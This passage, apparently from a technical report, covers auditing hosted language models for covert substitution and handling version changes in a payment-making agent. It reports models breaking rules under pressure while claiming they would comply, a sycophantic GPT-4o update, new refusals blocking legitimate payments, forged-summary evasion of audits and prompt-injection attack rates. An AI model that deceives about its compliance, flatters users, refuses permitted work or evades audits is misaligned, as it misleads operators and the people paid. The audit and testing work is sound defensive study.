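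### Fingerprints and the shadow-API audit

An operator can fingerprint a model by asking it a few questions that different models tend to answer differently, then comparing the replies with a library of replies from known models. LLMmap, a widely used tool, distinguishes 42 model versions with eight questions and over 95% accuracy, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). The library can be built from official APIs, so the method also works for closed-weight models.

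Later methods choose their probes differently. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the official API answers consistently and a cheaper model is likely to differ. In its evaluation, it detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 controls in which the model had not been substituted. With so few controls, the false-alarm rate could still be above 10%. IRIS asks for random digits or coin tosses, because models are bad at randomness and their biases differ. It can also estimate what share of the requests went to another model.

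The largest real-world application so far is the audit of shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). A shadow API, as the paper defines it, resells access to well-known models through an undocumented route, often to customers in countries the developer does not serve. To find these services, the team started with the published code of 2,113 papers accepted at two 2024 research conferences. Of these projects, 92 called a language-model API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow service. The team then searched GitHub for the services' web addresses, found more projects and more addresses, and repeated the search until it found nothing new.

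The team's final list had 17 services, which were used in 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

The team then chose three of the services for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. This gave 24 endpoints, counting each model on each service as one. LLMmap matched 11 of them (45.83%) to a model other than the one advertised, and another three to the advertised model but at an unusually large distance from the official version. On two of the services, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

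Zhang and colleagues warn that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove backend identity", and their own results support this caution. In two of the eleven failures, the fingerprint matched a larger model than the customer paid for: GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to supply a larger model, so these could well be errors by the tool. The endpoints identified as GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. A model with nine billion parameters should have done much worse. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3.3% when the team tested it on the same questions. The services may have sent different requests to different models, or the fingerprint may have identified the wrong one.

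The team built six endpoints to estimate LLMmap's error rate. Three served the model they advertised and three substituted another. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, with 3% false alarms and 5% misses. At those error rates, chance alone would not produce eleven failures in 24. But the three substitutions were copied from ones LLMmap had already flagged in the field, so the test provides little evidence about substitutions it might miss.

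An endpoint can pass a fingerprint check and still perform much worse than the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, through Google's official API, but about 37% through each of the three shadow services. All three had fingerprints that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team guesses that the services ran the genuine model but turned off or reduced its reasoning to save money.

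They advise anyone who has to use such a service to send at least 24 fingerprint probes, run a second kind of test and a private benchmark, and then repeat a few probes every day or every few thousand requests. Daily checks are sensible even with a reputable gateway, because a pass applies only to the period in which the operator ran the test.

### Comparing whole distributions

Model equality testing does without a library of suspects. The operator collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether both sets could come from one distribution. The usual measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two answers contain the same token, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. For answers from distributions $P$ and $Q$,

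$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The first two terms measure how much each model's answers resemble one another, and the last measures how much one model's answers resemble the other's. Suppose two answers from the same model agree at 12 positions on average, for either model, and two answers from different models agree at 9 on average. Then the squared MMD is $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If the models are identical, the expected value is 0.

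Any real sample gives an MMD slightly off zero, so the operator needs to know how large a value chance could produce. To estimate this with a permutation test, the operator mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two piles of the original sizes and calculates the MMD again. The p-value is the share of these shuffles, out of perhaps 1,000, that give an MMD at least as large as the original. If it is below 5%, the operator rejects the null hypothesis.

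Cai and colleagues tried this on 8-bit copies, with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. For the smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the copy. The test did better on the 70-billion-parameter models, but its power fell to about 5%, no better than chance, when only 20% of the answers came from the copy. In the shadow-API team's controlled trial, where a different model gave every answer, the same kind of test missed 18.67% of substitutions and had a false-alarm rate of 4.67%.

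The method is also sensitive to trivial differences. Zhu and colleagues found that it flagged one provider's copy of Mistral in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start. When they restored the space, the flagging rate fell to 21%. The method also needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider can notice someone sending the same prompt ten times.

Their own rank-based uniformity test needs only one API answer per prompt. The operator sends an ordinary prompt to the API and generates 100 answers to the same prompt on its own copy of the model. It scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens each chosen token stood, averaging the logarithms of those ranks. Then it finds where the API's answer falls among the 100, as a fraction $r$ between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the API runs the same model, every position is about equally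 likely, so over $n$ prompts the values of $r$ should spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread. It compares the $i$-th smallest value, $r_{(i)}$, with the place it would have in a perfectly even spread, $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$:

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_{(i)} - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts and averaged the power over every substitution share from 0 to 100%. Against 4-bit copies of Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, the rank test averaged 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, compared with 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 for MMD. Both tests failed to detect most 8-bit copies. The rank test averaged 0.05 for Gemma and for Mistral, the same as raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. It was much better at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to remove the model's safeguards, averaging at least 0.86.

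One audit takes only 100 API calls, but it also needs 10,000 answers generated by a local copy of the model. That requires the model's weights, which rules out closed models. The researchers did not test the method against a provider that knows how it works.

Both tests assume that the operator knows the provider's settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Honest providers vary these settings and seldom document them. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a test that allows for this variation. It measures how improbable each API answer is under a local copy of the claimed model, then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. A change of settings shifts the scores of all the answers together, so fitting the temperature removes most of its effect. Answers from another model tend to remain improbable after this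 step. The test counts the answers that remain improbable and raises an alarm if there are more than any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 honest endpoints tested. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one GPU. Its power to detect a substitution depended heavily on the substitute. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests.

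| Substitute | Length of answers | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | Up to 30 tokens | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | Up to 30 tokens | 0.29 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | Up to 30 tokens | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | Up to 400 tokens | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
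| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | Up to 400 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The last two rows show the same substitute model on two different platforms. The test detected it fairly well on one platform and almost never on the other, so detection can depend on how the substitute is run as well as on which model it is. Doubling the audit to 400 requests did not improve detection on the harder platform.

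Mei and colleagues also adapted the MMD and rank tests to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings. On short answers, neither adapted test detected any of the 10% substitutions they tried with 200 requests. The exact comparison deserves some caution because a company was evaluating its own method against its own versions of the competing tests. However, a test that tolerates more legitimate variation will also miss more substitutions. Mei and colleagues count some quantised weights as legitimate, so their own test is not designed to catch a provider that serves a quantised copy.

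### Evidence that needs the provider's help

Some APIs return log-probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose, and sometimes to a few alternatives. An operator with its own copy of the model can run the same text through it and compare the values. The values depend closely on the weights, so Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method, able to reveal even quantisation. But they found that the values also vary with the type of GPU and the version of the serving software, and they conclude that the method is not yet accurate enough. Of the 11 providers they surveyed in March 2025, four returned no log-probabilities and two returned them for a single token. A dishonest provider can also avoid the check by disabling log-probabilities.

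*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) moves the test to the reasoning summary, a short account of the model's reasoning that some services return with the answer. In its method, SUMMARK, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to pick a different set of words for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The auditor later counts these words, and if there are too few for the claimed model, something else probably wrote the summary.

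The researchers tested four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SUMMARK detected on average 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. It needs only one summary, while most of the tests above need a batch of answers. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced detection on mathematics to 79% on average. A forger who trained a substitute model on genuine summaries passed off up to 63% of the substitute's summaries as genuine, depending on the pair of models.

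The provider has to cooperate by running the auditor's add-on, and the result applies only to the summary. A provider could have the genuine model write the summary while a cheaper one writes the answer. The result therefore doesn't cover the invoice agent's payment call, which is the part that matters.

Attestation in trusted hardware is the only method here that tries to prove what ran instead of inferring it from the output. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. The process goes roughly like this:

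1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the hardware.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a kind of fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs it.
3. The operator checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches an approved value.

Large models run mainly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover the GPU as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the operator receives one signed report about the protected virtual machine and another about the GPU, and encryption protects the data travelling between them. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU's report establishes that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU running in its confidential mode. This does not identify the model, because a genuine GPU will run any model. To identify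 it, the measured software must also check the weights against a hash published by someone the operator trusts. Cai and colleagues add that the serving software should be open source, since otherwise the operator would be approving the fingerprint of a program it cannot inspect.

The protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by about 3%, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. With a single request, output fell by about 15%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an overhead of under 7% for a model of that size and almost none for one with 70 billion parameters.

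Operators can already buy attested inference. *πCreds* (2026) reports that many companies now run language models in hardware-isolated environments. This helps an operator only if one of these companies offers the model the operator needs, publishes the measurements and lets customers check them.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists what an operator must still trust after a successful check: the implementation of the trusted environment, the freshness of the list of approved software and the hardware vendor's attestation service. Researchers have also extracted attestation keys with a device placed between the processor and its memory, and anyone who holds such a key can sign false reports. Chip makers don't promise to prevent physical attacks, but the provider is the party with physical access to the server. Attestation is therefore a strong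 check on a provider that might cut corners in software, but a weaker one on a provider prepared to tamper with its own machines.

A gateway could show the operator a genuine report from an attested server but send the operator's request to a different one. The operator therefore needs evidence about the particular answer, either a signature on it that traces back to the attested environment or an encrypted connection that ends inside it.

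### Sixty test requests

Suppose a gateway sends 5% of the invoice agent's requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model, and the operator sends 60 test requests. The probability that all of them reach the genuine model is $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%, so the substitute answers at least one with a probability of about 95%. But all 60 answers look plausible, and the operator still has to recognise at least one of the roughly three that came from the substitute.

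Zhang and colleagues, who developed IRIS, give the probability of catching at least one as

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon q)^m$$

where $m$ is the number of requests and $q$ is the probability that the test recognises a substituted answer.

| Share of substituted answers the test recognises ($q$) | Chance of catching one in 60 requests | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 59 |
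| Half | 78% | 119 |
| One in ten | 26% | 598 |

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the test never mistakes a genuine answer for a substituted one. If it makes that mistake 1% of the time, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 60 answers from an honest gateway will look suspicious. To keep the chance of a false accusation below 5%, the operator has to wait for three suspicious answers before accusing the gateway. If the test recognises half of the substituted answers, the operator then has only about a 34% chance of catching the dishonest gateway.

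IRIS followed the same pattern on commercial models. For a typical pair of models, it needed about 64 requests to distinguish honest service from 5% substitution, and about 8 requests at 40% substitution, by a fairly lenient measure. In a stricter trial with 80 requests and 30% substitution, it detected the substitution 85% of the time on average. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, many of them closely related models, which the researchers had set aside as too hard to tell apart.

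The formula also holds only if the gateway chooses at random which requests to send to the cheaper model, and it may not. To save the most money, it might send only long requests there, such as an invoice with its purchase history. Short probes about random digits would then all reach the genuine model. A better test is to replay old invoices through the same account, mixed in with the day's normal work. The rank test and API-TAIL both work with ordinary prompts like these, if the operator has the weights.

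### When one call does the damage

These audits estimate how often substitution happens, but an agent can do serious harm in a single call. If the gateway substitutes 5% of requests at random, the wrong model writes about one payment call in 20, no matter how many test requests the operator has sent. An error in any earlier call for the same invoice can also carry through to the payment. If each invoice takes four calls, the wrong model handles at least one of them for about 19% of invoices.

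An audit can lead the operator to drop a bad gateway before losses grow, and it gives an investigator a starting point. But the result usually arrives after the payments have gone out, and passing the audit doesn't establish which model wrote the payment call the harness has just received. That requires evidence tied to the call itself, such as a signed answer from an attested server, and most operators probably don't have such evidence today.

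If an operator can't verify which model is answering, it is safer to assume that any model could be behind a payment call. The harness can compare the account number in the call with the one in the supplier's record, and hold the payment if they differ. This check takes one line of ordinary code and works the same way whichever model answered.

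## What happens to an agent when its model changes version?

Most model changes involve no deception. A provider releases a better version, retires an old one or updates its servers, and usually documents the change. The agent may still behave differently afterwards, because the operator designed its prompts, harness and tests around the old model's behaviour.

### Five kinds of change, and what pinning prevents

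Pinning means requesting a snapshot by its exact name instead of using an alias. It is the standard advice for avoiding unexpected changes, but it reliably prevents only one of the five below.

| What changes | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The alias | The provider points its "latest" name at a new snapshot | Yes |
| Availability | The provider retires the snapshot | No, though the operator usually learns the date in advance |
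| Serving software or precision | The provider rewrites the code that picks each token | No |
| Safeguards | The provider adds a filter around the model or edits its own hidden instructions | No |
| Routing | The provider sends the request to another of its models because the first is busy or retired | Only if the provider rejects the request instead |

The model behind an alias can change often. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An operator can't always tell from a name whether it is an alias. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, and gemini-2.5-flash as an alias for a version with the same name.

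Pinning an exact version name may not keep an agent on that version either. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later it announced that requests for that model now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. The substitution was not covert, but an operator that had pinned 3.7 Flash and did not read the release notes was running a model it had never tested.

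### How a new model changes the agent's actions

The easiest failures to notice are in the format of tool calls. In September 2026 Google replaced Antigravity, a ready-made agent that it hosts for developers. The new version renamed the tool that creates files, wrote parameter names in a different style, and edited files by replacing a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Developers who ran these tools on their own machines had 18 days to adapt their code before the old version shut down.

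A new model version can also format its tool calls differently, even if the tools haven't changed. Suppose the invoice agent's old model always wrote amounts as plain numbers, and the new one sometimes adds a currency symbol. If the harness checks each call against a schema (a machine-readable description of the permitted format), it rejects the call and the invoice is delayed. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* treats the lack of such a check as a reason to revise the prompt when a task has strict output requirements. A schema won't catch a call that is well formed but wrong, such as one with the day and month reversed in the payment date.

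An upgrade may also remove settings. Operators often set a low temperature to make an agent more consistent. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a request includes it. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, so operators who upgrade also have a new prompt to test.

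Changes in instruction following are harder to see. The invoice agent's prompt might tell the model to look up the purchase order before it schedules a payment. If a new version skips the lookup in one case out of fifty, the calls it produces still look normal. New refusals can also block legitimate payments. A new safeguard might make the model decline an invoice from a chemicals supplier, so the harness receives a written refusal where it expected a tool call. If the harness has no code to handle that case, it may retry all night or drop the invoice.

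Finally, a version change can break parts of the agent that the operator tuned to the old model. For example, the harness might send an invoice to a person for review whenever the model's answer contains "I am not certain", because the old model used that phrase when it was guessing. If the new model expresses doubt in other words, the filter stops catching anything, and the drop in doubtful invoices on the dashboard looks like an improvement.

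### Small losses over many steps

An agent takes many steps to finish a task, so a small drop in the reliability of each step can cause a large drop in the reliability of the whole task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and any failed step makes the task fail, then a task of $k$ steps succeeds with probability $p^k$.

| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 98% per step |
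|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 92% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% |
| 40 | 67% | 45% |

If an agent's success rate per step falls from 99% to 98%, its success rate on a 20-step task falls by about 15 percentage points. A benchmark of single answers would show only the one-point drop, which most people would ignore.

Both assumptions are rough. Agents often notice a failed step and try again. If the agent or its harness repairs half of all errors, the 20-step figures become about 90% and 82%, a smaller drop but still much more than one point. Errors also tend to cluster. A model that misreads one American date probably misreads them all, in which case most tasks are unaffected and nearly all the failures involve one group of suppliers.

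### Three changes under an unchanged name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the problem widely known. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks including mathematics, code, medical licensing questions and opinion surveys. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the task.

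The usual objection to this measure is that it confuses ability with habit. A model that always gave the same answer when asked whether a number is prime would score about 50% on an equal mix of primes and composites, whatever it knew about primes. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to GPT-4's reduced tendency to work step by step when asked. The distinction affects the remedy, since a new prompt may fix a habit, but it matters less to an operator whose old prompt has stopped working. The models are long obsolete, and the study is now mainly evidence that such shifts can happen within three months.

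In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and had to withdraw the update within days because it made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

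OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night, which changed the model's behaviour again without new weights. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was a chat product, but the same fault could make an agent that reads suppliers' emails give way more easily to a supplier who insists that an invoice is correct. The provider's tests covered what the provider thought to measure, which may not include an operator's own concerns.

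The third example involved no new model version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in its serving systems in August and September of that year:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
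- **Corrupted output.** A configuration error on 25 August occasionally made the model choose very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code.
- **A compiler bug.** New code for choosing tokens exposed a hidden fault that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Pinning the snapshot would not have protected an operator, because the faults were not in the weights. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's. Routing was also "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to reach the same wrong server. The invoice agent could therefore have processed most invoices normally while a badly configured server handled every step of a few others.

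Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations missed the degradation partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Since Anthropic struggled even with access to the servers, an operator is unlikely to diagnose such a fault from outside. The operator can still notice that its own success rate has dropped and slow the agent down.

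### What studies of upgrades have found

The most direct experiment on agents comes from *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which kept an agent's role description, memories and rules fixed and replaced only the model. The agent faced 96 situations from 12 regulated fields, in most of which somebody pressed it to break a rule, for example by pleading urgency. The experiment ran each situation five times for every combination of three models and four versions of the set-up, for a total of 5,760 runs.

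Under pressure, the agent chose a permitted action in 97.1% of runs with Gemma4-31B, 94.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 93.8% with GLM-5.3-Flash. Running the same model twice changed the result by at most 0.8 points. Replacing Gemma with GLM lowered the rate by 3.3 points, and replacing it with DeepSeek lowered it by 2.5, both more than chance would readily explain. Swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no clear difference. The 2.5-point result is fragile because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

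Before each situation, the researchers also asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model answered in every run that it would comply strongly, including the runs in which it then broke the rule. Asking a new model whether it will follow the payment policy therefore doesn't show whether it will do so.

The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no measurable effect on the other two models, which supports the worry about prompts tuned to one model. A note telling the agent that its model had changed but its values were the same did not help. Kang and colleagues also cite Goyal and Ray's study of an agent's memory across a model upgrade. Notes in a fixed format transferred reliably, but with compressed free-text notes, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 points, up or down depending on the direction of the move. An invoice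 agent that keeps its own notes on suppliers should probably store them in fixed fields.

These swaps were between models from different developers, which is a bigger change than most upgrades. Studies of successive versions from one developer find that a new version can be more accurate on average but still fail on cases the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 test invoices correctly and the new one handles 930. The new version may have corrected 50 of the old one's errors but introduced 20 new ones, so 20 suppliers whom the company used to pay correctly would now be paid incorrectly.

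*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found such losses across six benchmarks and five updates within model families. It also tested signals for predicting which answers were likely to get worse. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code. No single signal worked everywhere, so an operator can't rely on catching the losses by sending low-confidence cases to a person.

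The effect of an upgrade also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested six model families as judges of whether search results matched a query. In nearly all of them, each upgrade turned far more correct judgements into errors under one of two published prompts than under the other. These losses shrank as the models matured, which suggests that upgrades may be getting safer, at least for this task.

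A newer model version can also write less secure code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared code from successive models and found that security improved over a family's whole history, but not with every upgrade. GPT-5.6 Luna's code was less secure than that of the older GPT-5 mini in most of 16 categories of weakness, and three Chinese developers' model families went through a middle stage in which functionality improved faster than security. An operator that upgraded at one of those points would have lost security while most other measures improved. The paper recommends that developers rerun their security checks whenever they switch models.

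### How much notice providers give

Retirement sets the limit on how long an operator can stay on a pinned model. The three largest providers have different rules.

| Provider | Stated minimum notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail with a "not found" error |
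| Google | "Advance notice" of no stated length | They fail, or go to a successor |

OpenAI can retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave the original GPT-5 the full six months, from June to 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI does not explain the shorter period. When it retires a model, it also retires the versions that customers have fine-tuned from it.

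Anthropic gives close to its minimum notice before retiring a model. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, 14 months after release. It promises to keep newer models available for at least a year after release. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic tells cloud customers not to rely on an email notice. The invoice agent's operator therefore needs the date for the platform it uses, which may differ from the date on Anthropic's page.

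Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as turning the model off completely, but Google has sometimes kept a model's name working afterwards. It announced the end of the Gemini 3 Pro preview on 26 February 2026, shut the model down 11 days later and pointed its name at Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google can also push shutdown dates back. It had listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for the Gemini 2.5 models, but in September it said it would keep serving them until further notice to customers who already used them.

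For an agent that makes payments, a failed request is arguably better than one the provider forwards to a successor model. When the request fails, suppliers wait, but somebody looks at the logs and the company finds out about the change. When it is forwarded, payments continue, and the operator may first learn about the change from an incorrect payment. For an agent that only summarises documents, an outage would probably do more harm than a slightly different summary.

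A provider can also retire a model from one product but not another. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October 2026, but its list of API retirements still had no date for the model in mid-November. A company whose programmers used GPT-5.5 in Codex had to move them to another model, while its own agent could keep calling GPT-5.5 through the API. If the company had planned only from news of the retirement, it could have migrated the wrong system.

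Aliases cause similar confusion. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would still work after its August 2025 snapshot was shut down, and whether switching to the undated name was a safe way to migrate. Switching is not safe, because OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on the same day. Advice in the thread also became outdated quickly: a reply quotes GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5, but by mid-November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. According to *OpenAI API models*, a page on the tracking site endoflife.date, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Six months' notice is therefore less generous than it sounds, because the best replacement may not be released until most of that period has passed.

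Operators can automate part of this. OpenAI's API has a field that gives a model's shutdown date, and the harness could check it daily and alert somebody.

### Testing an upgrade

An upgrade test should show whether this agent, with its own prompt and tools, does its job at least as well on the new model. The operator starts by freezing a set of tasks with known correct outcomes. For the invoice agent, these would be old invoices, including awkward ones, with simulated tools so that no money moves. The operator then changes the model and, at first, nothing else. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI similarly recommends replacing the model name, keeping the reasoning setting for the first pass and making only the smallest prompt changes that the results require.

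Operators should keep their tests on their own systems. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service and its store of reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026, so an operator that kept its tests and prompts there had to move them just as several models were approaching retirement.

One run per task is not enough to compare model versions, because an agent's test can pass once and fail the next time with nothing changed (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). Running the old model twice shows how much the results vary without a version change. Kang and colleagues used this method to get their 0.8-point figure.

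The number of runs depends on the size of the fall the operator wants to detect. If the old version succeeds with probability $p_1$ and the new one with probability $p_2$, each version needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for 80% power $z_\beta$ is 0.84. For a fall from 95% to 90%, the bracket is $0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375$, and $7.84 \times 0.1375 / 0.0025$ gives about 430 runs per version.

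| Fall to detect | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | about 140 |
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 95% to 94% | about 8,100 |

A set of 20 test invoices can therefore detect only a very large fall. Even with 430 runs, the test misses a real five-point fall one time in five. The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which repeated runs on the same invoice are not. Ten runs on each of 43 invoices reveal a lot about performance on those 43 but less about performance on next month's invoices.

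A team can detect a fall with fewer invoices by giving both versions the same ones and counting only those on which they disagree. If 7% of all invoices go from right to wrong under the new version and 2% go from wrong to right, about 280 invoices are enough to detect the five-point fall. Grading whole tasks instead of single steps also helps. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98% in the success rate of single steps takes about 2,300 graded steps per version. Over 20-step tasks, the same fall lowers the success rate from 82% to 67%, which takes about 130 graded tasks per version to detect. The model does as much work either way, but people have far fewer outcomes to check.

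*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide. This is sensible because people otherwise tend to read a small test that found nothing as a pass. Bhardwaj also uses sequential testing, which checks the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough. This cut the number of runs by 78% in his experiments, but he is a single independent researcher evaluating his own tool, so the reduction may be smaller for other agents.

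The cost of 860 runs (430 for each version) varies widely. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so all 860 would cost $4,300 to $12,900. His own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each, and at that price 860 runs would cost around $26. An invoice agent that makes four short calls per invoice would probably cost closer to the lower figure.

Security cases need their own score, because a few successful attacks barely change an average over hundreds of ordinary invoices. These cases might include invoices with hidden instructions, false changes of bank details and suppliers who claim to need urgent payment. If none of 60 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be nearly 5%, and it takes about 300 attacks with no successes to lower that limit to 1%.

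A good test result justifies a staged release. At first the new model can process live invoices alongside the old one, while the harness discards the new model's payment calls and logs any that differ from the old model's. The new model can then handle a small share of low-value invoices, and later the rest. Staging limits the damage from a fault but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. Anthropic normally deploys to a small group first, and OpenAI had tried its GPT-4o update on a small group of users.

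*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found that rolling back a successful upgrade can lose more correct judgements than the upgrade itself did. The operator should therefore restore the old prompt, filters and settings together with the old model, and run the test set again. Rollback does not recover money already paid, and it is impossible once the provider has retired the old version, which is a good reason to upgrade some weeks before the deadline.

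*Recursive Governance* proposes a stricter rule for when a provider changes the model version. The operator must immediately suspend the affected agent, discard its old behavioural baseline, and reinstate it only after it passes validation against a new one. The paper allows no waiver for agents in its first two tiers. When an alias has already moved, suspension is hard to fault on safety grounds, but limiting the agent's permissions until it is re-authorised gives most of the same protection without leaving suppliers unpaid.

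### How long to stay on an old snapshot

An operator has reason to stay on the old model because it knows how that model behaves. The operator's existing tests and prompts still suit the model, and the finance director's approval still applies to it. Every upgrade puts some of this at risk for benefits the agent may not need. For example, an agent that already reads invoices correctly gains little from a model that is better at advanced mathematics.

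An operator that keeps an agent on an old model snapshot to avoid regressions also keeps that model's weaknesses. On *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark for agents, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4. *ToolHazard* (2026) also found that newer, more capable generations generally resisted such attacks better than their predecessors, though still not reliably. Attackers also have more time to learn what works against a model that doesn't change.

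Delay also makes the eventual move larger. An operator that stays on GPT-5 until the provider retires it and then adopts the recommended replacement skips every version in between. If the agent then behaves oddly, the operator has more differences to search through and no old version to compare it with.

For an agent that can move money, it is probably best to pin a snapshot, test each plausible successor when it appears, and upgrade when one passes or when about half the notice period has gone. A successor that fixes a weakness the agent is exposed to is worth testing faster. For an agent that only reads and summarises, an alias and an occasional check may be enough, since a bad week does little harm and the operator gets fixes automatically.

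## What does an agent depend on its model provider for?

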